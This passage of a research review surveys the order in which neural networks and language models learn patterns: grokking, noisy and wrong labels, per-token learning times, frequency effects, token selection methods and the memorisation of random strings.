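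Paren's MLP and Transformer also differed on noisy parities, with the Transformer doing better at low predictivity and the MLP doing better on long strings. In another test, each input contained five weak parities, each right 60% of the time, and one strong parity that was always right. A majority vote of the weak parities is right for about 68% of examples. With 8,000 training examples, both networks fitted nearly all the training data, but they struggled to use the strong parity on new data once it had ten or more bits, or fourteen if the weak ones had only two. When every training example was new, the MLP improved but the Transformer often did worse.

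These comparisons do not isolate the effect of architecture. The Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and a lower learning rate, and only the Transformer used dropout and weight decay. Paren chose the sizes so that both networks would succeed on some parities and fail on others.

### When noisy inputs favour a simpler rule

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, randomly flipped some bits in each training string but kept the answer for the original string. They then tested the trained networks on clean strings. Transformers learned parities of 4 out of 20 bits, and majority votes among three or five bits, more reliably than LSTMs, an older type of sequence network. But transformers usually failed on random rules, in which a coin flip had set the answer for each combination of five to eight relevant bits.

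The main reason is that noise can make a different rule the best predictor. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if two bits are both ones, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.3. When both noisy bits are ones, the chance that both original bits were ones is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the best prediction is "no" for every string. In the experiments, Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings while getting clean ones wrong. A model can therefore have almost no excess loss without having learned the rule that produced the data.

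Under this noise, the true rule remains the best predictor for parity and for majority votes over an odd number of bits. For most random rules, the best predictor has lower sensitivity than the true rule. Sensitivity is the average number of bits whose individual flipping would change the answer.

So far, this is a fact about the data more than about the network. To test the network's own bias, Peters and colleagues built a case in which the true rule and a much less sensitive one were about equally accurate on noisy strings. The Transformers learned the less sensitive one. Some learned the true rule when the loss included a reward for sensitivity, but only within a narrow range of reward strengths. LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, but because they overfit the training strings. The effects depend on fairly high noise rates, which natural data may not have.

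### Grokking: the rule comes long after memorisation

A network sometimes learns a difficult rule only long after it has fitted the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues named this delay in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small Transformers on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 gives 110 − 97 = 13. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 13 comes after 12. The network saw some of the equations and had to fill in the rest of the table.

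In the best-known run from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network trained on half of a modular division table fitted its roughly 4,650 training equations in under 1,000 steps. It took almost a million steps to reach similar accuracy on the other half, with little sign of generalisation before step 100,000. This run used no weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training.

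The delay also depends on how much of the table is used for training. When a network learning to combine permutations was trained on about 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training and held-out equations rose almost together. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

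Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of all additions modulo 113. It fitted these quickly, but test accuracy rose only after about 10,000 passes through the data. By then the network was treating each number as an angle on a circle and adding the angles. Its score for a candidate answer c to a + b was approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

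cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k. When c is correct, every cosine equals 1. For other values of c, the cosines differ and tend to cancel.

Knowing this method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how well the network would do with only these five components, or without them. Both measures changed gradually before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the examples, then developed the circular method alongside the memorised answers, and finally weight decay removed those answers. The jump came in this final stage, so the network starts to learn the rule earlier than test accuracy suggests, though still after memorising the examples.

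Even when networks learn a rule late, they can learn an easier pattern before memorising. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) found that networks trained on modular division quickly learn that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly raises test accuracy slightly above chance. They then memorise the training equations, which makes them worse than chance on the other test equations, before they learn division itself.

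### Speed and efficiency

A network that has memorised its training data perfectly can still switch later to a solution that generalises. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this switch to weight decay, which penalises large parameters. The paper calls a solution efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters. In this account, grokking requires the generalising solution to be slower to learn than the memorising one but more efficient. In a simple simulation, generalisation was no longer delayed when the two solutions were equally fast to learn, and the generalising solution never took over when it was less efficient.

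Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because each new example needs its own adjustment. A general rule is equally efficient however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient. As this implies, a network that had already learned the rule lost it when they continued training it on a much smaller dataset. Near the critical size, one network improved late in training but reached only 83% test accuracy. These successful predictions are good evidence that efficiency explains which solution a network learns under weight decay. Efficiency can't fully explain grokking, because Power and colleagues also observed it without weight decay.

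Efficiency also doesn't predict which solution comes first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) compared how long Transformers of many sizes took to learn modular division with how long they took to memorise an equal amount of data with random labels. Small networks learned the division rule with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Both times fell as networks grew, but memorisation time fell more, and beyond a certain size memorisation came first.

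The network size at which the two times crossed predicted the size at which consistent grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten datasets, but the predictions were typically about 48% too high. The measured time to learn the rule also includes any delay from simultaneous memorisation. Even so, the experiment shows that changing only the network's size can reverse the order.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced this delay, known as grokking, on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They attribute it to the overall size of the weights, because training loss can be low for any sufficiently large weights, while test loss is low only within a middle range.

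### Arithmetic tables with wrong answers

Image classifiers usually lose accuracy as they fit wrong labels. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of the modular addition table, with random answers for 35% of the training equations. Without weight decay or similar measures, the networks memorised the wrong answers but still reached nearly 100% accuracy on held-back equations.

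The network used largely separate neurons to memorize the wrong answers and to add correctly. Some neurons had weights that repeated periodically, as the circular method requires, while others had irregular weights. When the researchers removed neurons starting with the most irregular, the network stopped producing the memorized wrong answers but still added correctly. Removing the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect.

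In experiments by Doshi and colleagues, a network trained with weight decay first fitted all its training data, including the wrong answers, and learned to add. Then it unlearned the wrong answers. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to about 65% because it now gave the true sum for the corrupted equations as well. With too many wrong answers or too few equations, it only memorised. The results show that fitting wrong labels need not damage a rule the network has learned.

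### The learning rate can reverse the order

The order of learning can also change when the data and the network stay the same. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) considers data with two kinds of pattern. One is noisy and takes many examples to learn accurately, but a linear classifier can fit it. The other has almost no variation, so a few examples are enough to learn it, but it needs a more complicated decision boundary. Most examples contain both patterns, and the rest contain only one.

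They proved that a two-layer network with a small learning rate learns the low-variation pattern first. Its loss on examples with both patterns then becomes small, so those examples contribute little gradient for learning the noisy pattern. The network has to learn that pattern mainly from the few examples that contain only the noisy pattern. With a large learning rate, random variation in the updates keeps disrupting the precise weights that the low-variation pattern's complicated boundary requires. The network therefore learns the noisy pattern first, from all the examples that contain it, and learns the low-variation pattern after the learning rate falls.

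To test this on photographs, the researchers added a 7-by-7-pixel patch to CIFAR-10 images. The patch identified the class, but not in a way that a linear classifier could easily use. About 20% of the training images had only a photograph, 16% had only a patch, and 64% had both. With a small learning rate, the network learned the patches almost immediately and reached only 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with about 83% when it was trained at the same rate on ordinary photographs alone. With a large learning rate, the network ignored the patches until the rate dropped at epoch 30.

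The patches were about as common as the photographs and varied far less, yet the network learned them first or last depending on the learning rate. Adding noise inside the network also delayed learning of the patches at a small learning rate, which supports the proposed mechanism. However, the proof uses a simplified form of random noise, and the researchers designed the patches to produce the effect.

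### What makes a deterministic rule easy to learn early

Gradient descent learns a rule more easily if partial versions of it already reduce the loss. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, multiplying bits gives their parity. A network can learn the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which includes a three-bit parity, by starting with x₁ and adding one bit at a time. The parity x₁x₂x₃ on its own has no smaller part that is useful to learn first. Abbe and others call the first target's structure the staircase property and, as Paren notes, proved that a version of it is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to efficiently learn rules that depend on only a few bits. Ordinary addition also has parts that are useful alone, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers. This may help explain why language models trained on sums with some wrong answers can learn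 to add before they fit the errors.

The rule also has to recur in enough different examples to make memorising them a poor alternative to learning it. But too much variety early in training can hurt learning. When Paren trained a Transformer on parities with 80,000 strings available, the best of three schedules used only a tenth of the strings for the first 90% of training, then all of them.

Finally, the architecture and the form of the input have to make the rule easy to express. Power and colleagues found that Transformers tend to need less data for operations such as x + y, where order doesn't matter, than for related ones such as x − y. They suggest that a Transformer can learn the symmetric operations by ignoring the positions of the inputs. The form of the input can matter even more. Song and Ye cite Pearce and others as showing that a network can learn modular addition without delay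 if its numbers are already arranged on a circle.

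## The order in which language models learn the tokens of real text

In a parity task, researchers control how often a pattern occurs and how hard it is to find. They can't control this in ordinary text, but they can measure what a model learns from it by taking saved copies of the model (checkpoints) from different points in training and recording each one's loss on every token of the same held-out text.

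Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, did this with more than 110 training runs. Their largest models had about 6 billion parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens. Their longest run trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The training text mixed Chinese and English with mathematics, books, papers and code.

### When the loss on a token drops

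A language model's average loss falls smoothly during training. After a short initial period, it roughly follows a power law:

L(t) = k · t^(−α) + E

where t is the number of training steps, E is the level that the loss approaches, and k and α are constants. The loss on a single token behaves differently. It typically stays high, drops within a short interval and then levels off. Wang, Yang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the loss on each token:

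loss(t) ≈ ℓ + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here ℓ is the loss after the drop, Δ is the size of the drop and λ is its abruptness. The learning time, τ, is the step at which the loss has fallen halfway. Suppose the loss on a token falls from 9 bits to 1 bit, with τ = 5,000 and λ = 0.01. The loss is then 5 bits at step 5,000, and most of the fall, from 8.2 to 1.8 bits, takes about 440 steps.

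When the researchers trained the same model three times with different random seeds, the loss on a given token dropped at a similar time in each run. The timing therefore depends mainly on the token and its context, not on chance.

A learning time only summarizes a token's loss curve. The fitted curve allows one main drop, so a token that a model learns in two stages gets a single time. The loss on one token also differs from excess loss. After "she opened the", the loss on "umbrella" may rise during training as the model learns that "door" is more likely. The fits allow for rising losses, but a token that looks unlearned may belong to a context that the model has learned as well as possible.

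### How sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

At any moment, the average loss falls at a rate equal to the average of the rates for all the tokens. Most tokens contribute almost nothing, because their drop is either over or still to come. If all the drops have about the same shape, the rate depends on how many tokens are dropping at the time:

−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ

The function p(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, and g is the average rate at which a token's loss falls around its learning time. If the average loss above E shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, for example, the rate at which it falls shrinks in proportion to t^(−3/2), so the model must learn about 32 times as many tokens per thousand steps around step 1,000 as around step 10,000.

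Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the measured learning times roughly followed a power law, with many early times and a long tail of late ones. Using these times and the same shape for every token's drop in loss, they reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell. The method also worked when they replaced training steps with the amount of data (50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens) or with model size (60 models with 400 million to 6 billion parameters).

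Part of this agreement is guaranteed because the average loss is the average of the token losses, so accurate curves for the tokens must produce an accurate average curve. The informative finding is that late drops in token loss look much like early ones. Otherwise, the number of tokens whose loss is dropping would not determine how fast the average loss falls.

The measurements don't explain why learning times follow a power law. The researchers suggest that specific patterns outnumber general ones in language, but that each specific pattern is rarer and takes longer to learn. A model can predict a token well only after learning every pattern it needs, so the token takes as long to learn as the slowest of those patterns. This explanation is a sketch based on assumed growth rates. It resembles the word-pair model, in which rare contexts also produce a long tail of slow learning.

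### Which tokens come early

Wang, Yang and colleagues compared average learning times across groups of tokens and found that models learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, with only small exceptions. Models also learned tokens that depend on nearby text earlier than those that depend on distant text. The researchers measured this dependence by the shortest stretch of preceding text that gave 90% of the predictive performance available with the full context. Average learning time rose steadily with this length, up to tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context.

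Models learned books, papers and general web text first, then mathematics and factual material, and then question answering, explicit reasoning and code, with code last on average. The drops in loss happened at different times in different domains but had nearly the same shape.

In real text, a token's frequency, the amount of context needed to predict it and its domain tend to vary together. The word "the" is common, has a grammatical function and can often be predicted from the previous few words. A variable name in a computer program may be rare, may depend on a line 200 tokens earlier, and belongs to a domain with its own conventions. Averages for one property at a time therefore can't show which property delays learning.

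In the same study, the researchers also trained a transformer on an artificial task, evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo 23, of lengths 1 to 10, and measured the loss only on the answer. Each length made up a tenth of the data and every answer was fully determined, but the model still learned short expressions first and long ones last. Neither the frequency of each length nor the predictability of the answers can explain this order. Frequency may still play some part, because there are more possible long expressions, so any particular one is rarer than a particular short one. The average loss fell almost in a straight line rather than along a power law, which supports the claim that the spread of learning times shapes the loss curve.

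Reordering real text separates the causes less well. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same passages, either shuffled or sorted by word frequency, by the age at which people typically learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. Using a statistical analysis of the models' weights, they found that the models went through the same sequence of training phases with every order, but the time spent in each phase differed. But sorting by word frequency also moved GitHub code towards the beginning and web pages towards the end, so they don't attribute the effects to word frequency alone.

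### Varying frequency directly

In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models of increasing size on artificial facts about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The common and rare facts were of the same kind, so this isolates the effect of frequency better than real text does. They divided the facts into four frequency classes. As models grew, loss fell first on the most common facts, then on the rarer classes in order. Each model also had a frequency threshold below which it failed to learn facts, even after thorough training. Because the study compares finished models, it shows which facts a model of a given size can learn, but does not directly show the order in which a model learns them during training.

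*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Chung and Kim, 2025) keeps the text the same but divides it into tokens differently, increasing the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. Nearly all of the 2,500 most common words were single tokens from the start, so the extra tokens mostly widened the gap in frequency between common and rare tokens. In models with 85 million parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), the average loss on the 2,500 most common words fell by about 0.1 nats, while loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats. Overall loss still fell slightly, from 3.18 to 3.14, because the common words accounted for about three-quarters of it.

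Chung and Kim attribute the worse predictions of rare words to a lack of data. A model can learn about a rare word made of familiar pieces from other words that contain those pieces, but it has to learn a rare word with its own token mostly from that word's few examples. This explanation fits the argument that gradient descent favours whatever many examples share. The average loss can therefore fall even while predictions of rare words get worse.

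### Frequent words settle early but change less per exposure

A word's embedding is the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, followed embeddings through 153 checkpoints of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 186 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. For each group of words, they compared the distances between the words' embeddings with the distances at the end of training.

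The embeddings of the 100 most frequent words approached their final arrangement much faster than those of the next 100, and less frequent words took longer still. But the order reversed when the researchers measured progress by how often each word had appeared in training instead of by training steps. Frequent words settle early because they appear so often, even though their embeddings change less with each exposure.

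Rarer words also kept traces of their random starting values. At the end of training, the distances between them still correlated with the distances at the start, but the correlation had disappeared for the 100 most common words. The words that moved closest together between step 20,000 and the end of training were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals.

Grammatical words such as "the" and "of" settled earlier than words such as "cat". The grammatical words are also much more common, so Papadimitriou and Prince say they can't tell whether frequency or grammatical function is responsible.

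Other evidence also suggests that exposure matters more than the stage of training. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when models form linear representations of relations such as the one between a band and its lead singer. In a linear representation, a linear formula approximates how the model gets from "John Lennon" to "The Beatles". These representations appeared once the names in a relation reached a certain average frequency in the training data, whether early or late in training.

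### Guessing the familiar name before comparing

Frequency can also affect what a model does before it has learned a task. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from which name had appeared more often in training so far, which name came first in the question, and which answer was correct. They then measured how much worse the predictions became when they left out each factor.

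Small models with 163 million parameters could not learn the task from natural text alone, so the researchers added sentences that made correct comparisons. When these made up 0.1% of the data, the models first favoured the more frequent name, most strongly around step 200. Next they tended to choose the first or the last name regardless of the question. From about step 2,500, they increasingly chose the correct answer. With 0.01% or less, they never learned to compare, and with 1% they went directly from favouring the more frequent name to comparing correctly.

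The preference for frequent names makes sense because a language model early in training gives common tokens a high probability in every context, so it tends to choose the more common of two names without comparing anything. When Chan and colleagues trained models on text that mentioned all the countries about equally often, this preference became much weaker and the models learned to compare sooner. This is good evidence that name frequency matters, although selecting different passages also changed the subjects the text covered.

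The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models trained on natural text. At the first available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, name frequency best predicted its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model can't have been choosing frequent names because it partly knew the answers. When asked which country is larger, the 32-billion-parameter model began to use the correct method after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did.

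### Choosing training data by when models learn it

If a model mostly improves on tokens near their learning time, training on those tokens more often should help. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this with a 290-million-parameter model. They trained a reference model, measured the learning times of a billion tokens, and ranked passages by the share of tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then restarted training from step 2,000, sampling the highest-ranked passages more often and the lowest-ranked ones less often. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data.

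The researchers changed the sampling of whole passages because a model has to read the earlier tokens to predict the later ones. A second version, which continually updated the sampling using predicted loss curves, gave a similar speed-up of about 12% over a 5-billion-token run. Both tests used a small model and required extra computation to measure the curves beforehand.

The gains were larger in the arithmetic task, where the researchers had more control. They moved ten percentage points of the training data from examples the model had learned early to examples it was about to learn. Depending on when they did this, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The loss on individual examples dropped earlier but no more steeply. Since the researchers changed how often the examples occurred, this is causal evidence that frequency affects learning time, at least for examples a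 model is about to learn. Extra copies of much easier or harder examples had little effect.

Other methods select individual tokens. Lin and colleagues introduced Rho-1, the best known, in 2024. According to the summary in *ssToken* (2025), which proposes a later method for fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues found four patterns when they continued training a language model: loss on a token stayed low, stayed high, fell or rose. Rho-1 aims to train on the tokens whose loss can fall. It uses a reference model trained on high-quality text and scores each token by

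score = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

If a token has a loss of 6 bits under the current model and 1 bit under the reference model, the score is 5, so the current model probably has something to learn from it. If the loss is 6 bits under both, the score is zero. The token may be noise, or the reference model may not have learned it either. Researchers call this score "excess loss", but it only approximates how far the current model's loss is above the lowest possible loss, since it depends on how good the reference model is.

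*ESLM* (2025) does without the separate reference model, which takes a lot of compute to train. It selects tokens with high loss or high entropy, estimated from an early exit partway through the layers of the model being trained. This avoids training on tokens that the model already predicts well, but high loss alone doesn't show whether the model has yet to learn a token or nobody could predict it.

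### A token is both a target and part of the context

In an image classifier, the labels are separate from the images, but a language model is trained to predict each token and also uses that token as input when predicting later ones. Replacing a word in the training text therefore adds both label noise and input noise. The loss on the replacement measures only how hard it is to predict, and any harm it does as context appears in the losses on later tokens.

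In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated these effects. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a collection of web pages with either random tokens or plausible ones suggested by a small language model. In "she opened the door and walked through", for example, "door" might become "seventeen" (random) or "window" (plausible). A language model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 nats on the original tokens, 6.6 on the plausible replacements and 17.4 on the random ones.

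They then trained GPT-2-large on 9 billion tokens in several ways. In some runs, the replacements appeared only as targets, so the model read "door" but had to predict "window". In others, they appeared only as context, so the model had to predict "door" but then read "window" when predicting "and walked through". In the remaining noisy runs, they appeared as both. They measured the damage as the increase in loss on clean text compared with a model trained without replacements.

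The random tokens did more damage than the plausible ones when used as targets, but less when used as context. When the replacements served as both, the two kinds did similar damage overall, even though the losses on the replacement tokens themselves differed greatly. The reversal also occurred in other models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and at replacement rates as low as 3%.

A likely explanation is that "seventeen" is so out of place that a model can learn to ignore it, while "window" looks like any other word. In a further experiment that supports part of this explanation, Yuan and colleagues varied how well replacements fitted the text before and after them. When the model had to predict the replacements, a better fit with the earlier text always reduced the damage. When the replacements served as context, a better fit with the earlier text reduced the damage slightly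 if they also fitted the later text, but increased the damage if they did not.

This limits what researchers can achieve by leaving out the loss on bad tokens. Even when Yuan and colleagues gave the training procedure the exact positions of all the plausible replacements, ignoring the loss there repaired none of the damage, and in GPT-2 it made the damage slightly worse. Keeping the loss but marking the same positions in the model's input repaired about 40% of the damage. Rho-1 and similar methods may still save effort on tokens that a model can't learn, but they leave those tokens in the context. The positions of real errors aren't known in advance, so the 40% doesn't predict what marking could achieve in practice.

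### What repetition does to predictable and unpredictable tokens

When good text is scarce, developers train on it repeatedly. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this by further training existing language models on a mix of mathematical and general text. In a preliminary study with 100 million distinct tokens of mathematics, they kept the total training budget at 5 billion tokens and varied the number of epochs on the mathematics from 1 to 30, and more repetition improved accuracy on mathematical problems. In a longer run of up to 180 epochs, accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs and then fell sharply, while validation loss rose.

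To see which tokens were responsible, they grouped the validation tokens by how confidently the original model predicted them. Loss on the most predictable half quickly fell to near zero and stayed there. Loss on the least predictable quarter fell at first, then rose substantially.

A token that a model already predicts almost perfectly contributes very little to the gradient, so the researchers' suggestion that predictable tokens come to dominate training is doubtful. A simpler explanation is that memorising predictable text does less harm, because new text tends to continue in the same way. If a model memorises that one passage continues "she opened the letter", it may become too confident of "letter" in similar passages where the next word is "door". But if it memorises that "York" follows "New", it will usually be right elsewhere too.

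Their remedy, EntroDrop, hides some of the predictable (low-entropy) tokens during training on the mathematics, replacing each with an average embedding. It hides few at first and more as overfitting becomes likely. The main experiments used a smaller set of 20 million distinct tokens. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the best average score on mathematics was 45.5% with EntroDrop, 44.8% with random hiding and 44.5% with neither. For code, EntroDrop raised the average from 29.0% to 33.0%, but random hiding reached 32.9%, so the evidence for choosing tokens by entropy is modest. In one comparison, validation loss reached its minimum after 50 epochs instead of 25, which suggests that EntroDrop delays overfitting but doesn't prevent it.

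### Entropy measured with another model

In the EntroDrop experiments, "high entropy" means that the original model was uncertain about a token. A word may be hard to predict because many words would fit, or because the model hasn't learned the relevant rule. The last digit of a sum has zero conditional entropy, but a model that can't add will be unsure of it. The high-entropy group may therefore contain both unpredictable tokens and deterministic ones that are hard to learn. Sorting tokens by the original model's confidence also partly sorts them by their initial loss, so the confident group's low loss early on is unsurprising.

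Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, avoided this problem with artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the previous one, so that they could calculate the entropy exactly. They trained models repeatedly on 2 million tokens and divided the final loss on new sequences into four parts:

final loss = H + (L_abundant − H) + (L_min − L_abundant) + (final loss − L_min)

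H is the entropy, L_abundant is the loss that the same kind of model reaches with plentiful data, and L_min is the lowest loss it reaches on the small dataset. The last part is the rise in loss after that minimum. Shin and Kim have good reason to attribute this rise to memorisation, because training loss fell far below H, and with plentiful data the loss rose by at most 0.004 nats after its minimum.

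Shin and Kim then replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones during training, while keeping the correct targets. This raised the final loss by 0.23 nats on the most predictable sequences. As the sequences became less predictable, replacement began to lower the final loss instead, by up to 3.35 nats. Replacement never improved the minimum loss in these runs, so in the case with the largest improvement, the loss without replacement must have risen by at least 3.35 nats after its minimum. Repetition can therefore greatly worsen predictions of unpredictable data, as the EntroDrop results suggest, and this result doesn't depend on a second model's estimate of entropy. However, Shin and Kim compared separate datasets, whereas in ordinary text the same parameters have to predict both predictable and unpredictable tokens.

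## Language models trained on random strings and wrong answers

A language model trained on ordinary text can learn general patterns and memorise details at the same time, which makes the two hard to tell apart. A string of random letters has almost no general patterns. Once a model knows which letters occur and how often, it can improve only by memorising the string. Speicher, Khan and colleagues used such strings to study memorisation on its own in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024).

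The researchers made random strings of up to 1,024 letters, drawing each letter independently from an alphabet of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 letters and treating it as a separate token. They then trained a language model on one string for 100 epochs, or full passes through the string. The models came from the Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 families, had 70 million to 13 billion parameters, and had already learned from ordinary text. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave its highest probability to the letter that came next.

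### Guessing, then memorising

Accuracy rose in two stages. By about epoch 8, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had reached the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% for a two-letter alphabet and about 4% for a 26-letter one. It had learned to give almost all of its probability to the letters in the alphabet, out of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, and to divide that probability almost evenly among them. Speicher and colleagues call this the guessing phase. In the memorisation phase that followed, the model gave more probability to the correct letter at each position, and accuracy climbed towards 100%. It memorised the letters in no particular order, and early on it often forgot some of them.

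Like other networks, the models learned the most widely shared pattern first, which here was the string's alphabet. Every position in the string gives evidence about the alphabet, but only the position itself gives evidence about which letter belongs there. Models that started from random parameters went through the same phases more slowly.

The Llama 2 models skipped the guessing phase because they could already work out the alphabet from the first 100 or so letters of the string. But when the alphabet consisted of unrelated tokens, such as "Europe" and "ultrasonic", the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also went through a guessing phase.

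Training can also end before memorisation starts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports training LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a language model whose own parameters stay fixed, on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained 704 bits of information. With the largest dataset, the adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B reduced the loss on unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. After 16,000 steps, its loss on every training sequence was still at least 704 bits, so it had only partly learned the overall statistics of the tokens and had not begun to memorise individual sequences.

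### Low-entropy strings take longer to memorise

Speicher and colleagues found that models memorised strings with small alphabets more slowly, even though these strings contain less information. The guessing phase lasted equally long for every alphabet, and accuracy at the end of it was higher for small alphabets. As the models then memorised the strings, accuracy on those with 13- and 26-letter alphabets overtook accuracy on those with small alphabets.

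The table gives some calculated properties of 1,024-letter strings. The last column shows how many preceding letters are needed to identify a position, meaning that at least 93% of positions follow a sequence of that length that occurs nowhere else in the string.

| Letters in alphabet | Bits per letter | Bits in the string | Accuracy of guessing | Preceding letters needed to identify a position |
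|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1,024 | 50% | 14 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2,048 | 25% | 7 |
| 7 | 2.81 | 2,875 | 14% | 5 |
| 13 | 3.70 | 3,789 | 8% | 4 |
| 26 | 4.70 | 4,813 | 4% | 3 |

The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model took 29 epochs to reach 99% accuracy on a string drawn from a 26-letter alphabet. After 100 epochs, it still had not fully memorised the strings drawn from two- and four-letter alphabets. It therefore stored roughly 165 bits per epoch from the 26-letter string and at most about 10 from the two-letter one. The learning rate fell steadily during training, which may exaggerate this gap, because strings that were memorised more slowly received more of their training at low rates.

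The cause could be the number of different letters or the entropy. To separate the two, Speicher and colleagues made strings that used all 26 letters but had enough extra "a"s to match the entropy of each smaller alphabet. At one bit per letter, about 89% of the string is "a". The models guessed these low-entropy strings well and memorised them slowly, much as they had with small alphabets, so the number of different letters was not the cause.

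When letters are independent, the entropy of the letter frequencies equals the conditional entropy, so this control does not show that models memorise predictable text more slowly. Speicher and colleagues separated the two quantities by giving each letter a preferred successor that was 4, 16 or 64 times as likely to follow it as any other letter. This made the next letter easier to predict while keeping all letters equally common overall. The models used this regularity to guess better, yet they finished memorising at about the same epoch. Slow memorisation therefore went with uneven letter frequencies or a small alphabet, not with predictability from context.

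### Do repeated contexts explain the difference?

Speicher and colleagues suggest that short contexts may be part of the explanation, because a few preceding letters identify the next one better when the string has high entropy. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, shows how large this effect could be. In a 26-letter string, three preceding letters are usually enough to identify a position. In a two-letter string, even ten are not enough, because there are only 1,024 possible ten-letter sequences, so on average each position shares its sequence with one other. If the same sequence comes before "a" in one place and "b" in another, the two examples train the model toward opposite predictions until it learns to use more of the context.

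One of their experiments fits this explanation. They replaced all but the last few letters of the context with random letters from the same alphabet. Once the Pythia model had memorised most of a string drawn from a 26-letter alphabet, it could still predict nearly every letter from less than a tenth of the original context. Short contexts worked less well with smaller alphabets.

Two other results count against the idea that repeated contexts are the main obstacle to memorisation. In models that started from random parameters, short contexts were not enough to recall the letters, but low-entropy strings still took longer to memorise. The strings with preferred successors are a stronger test, because they contain many more repeated contexts. With 26 letters and a 64-fold preference, each position would share its three preceding letters with about ten others on average, compared with 0.06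 in an ordinary string drawn from 26 letters. If repeated contexts were the main obstacle, the models should have memorised these strings much more slowly, but they did not.

The size of the model's errors probably isn't the whole explanation either. At the end of the guessing phase, the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.5 with a two-letter alphabet and 0.04 with a 26-letter one. Under cross-entropy loss, this makes the push towards the correct letter about twice as strong for the larger alphabet, but the difference in bits stored per epoch was at least sixteenfold. Speicher and colleagues say they have no theory that accounts for all their results.

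### Capacity and speed are different things

The models had enough capacity to store the strings they learned slowly. Morris and colleagues estimate that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could store several billion bits. They also measured how much models stored when each random token carried between 7 and 12 bits, and the totals stayed within 3% of what this estimate predicted. The information per token therefore had little effect on how much a model could eventually store, at least in this range. Speicher and colleagues' strings all had less information per token than the strings in this range.

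How fast a model memorises also depends on what it has memorised before. After Speicher and colleagues trained the Pythia model on 15 random strings, one after another, it needed 8 epochs instead of 29 to memorise a new 26-letter string. It also gradually forgot the earlier strings.

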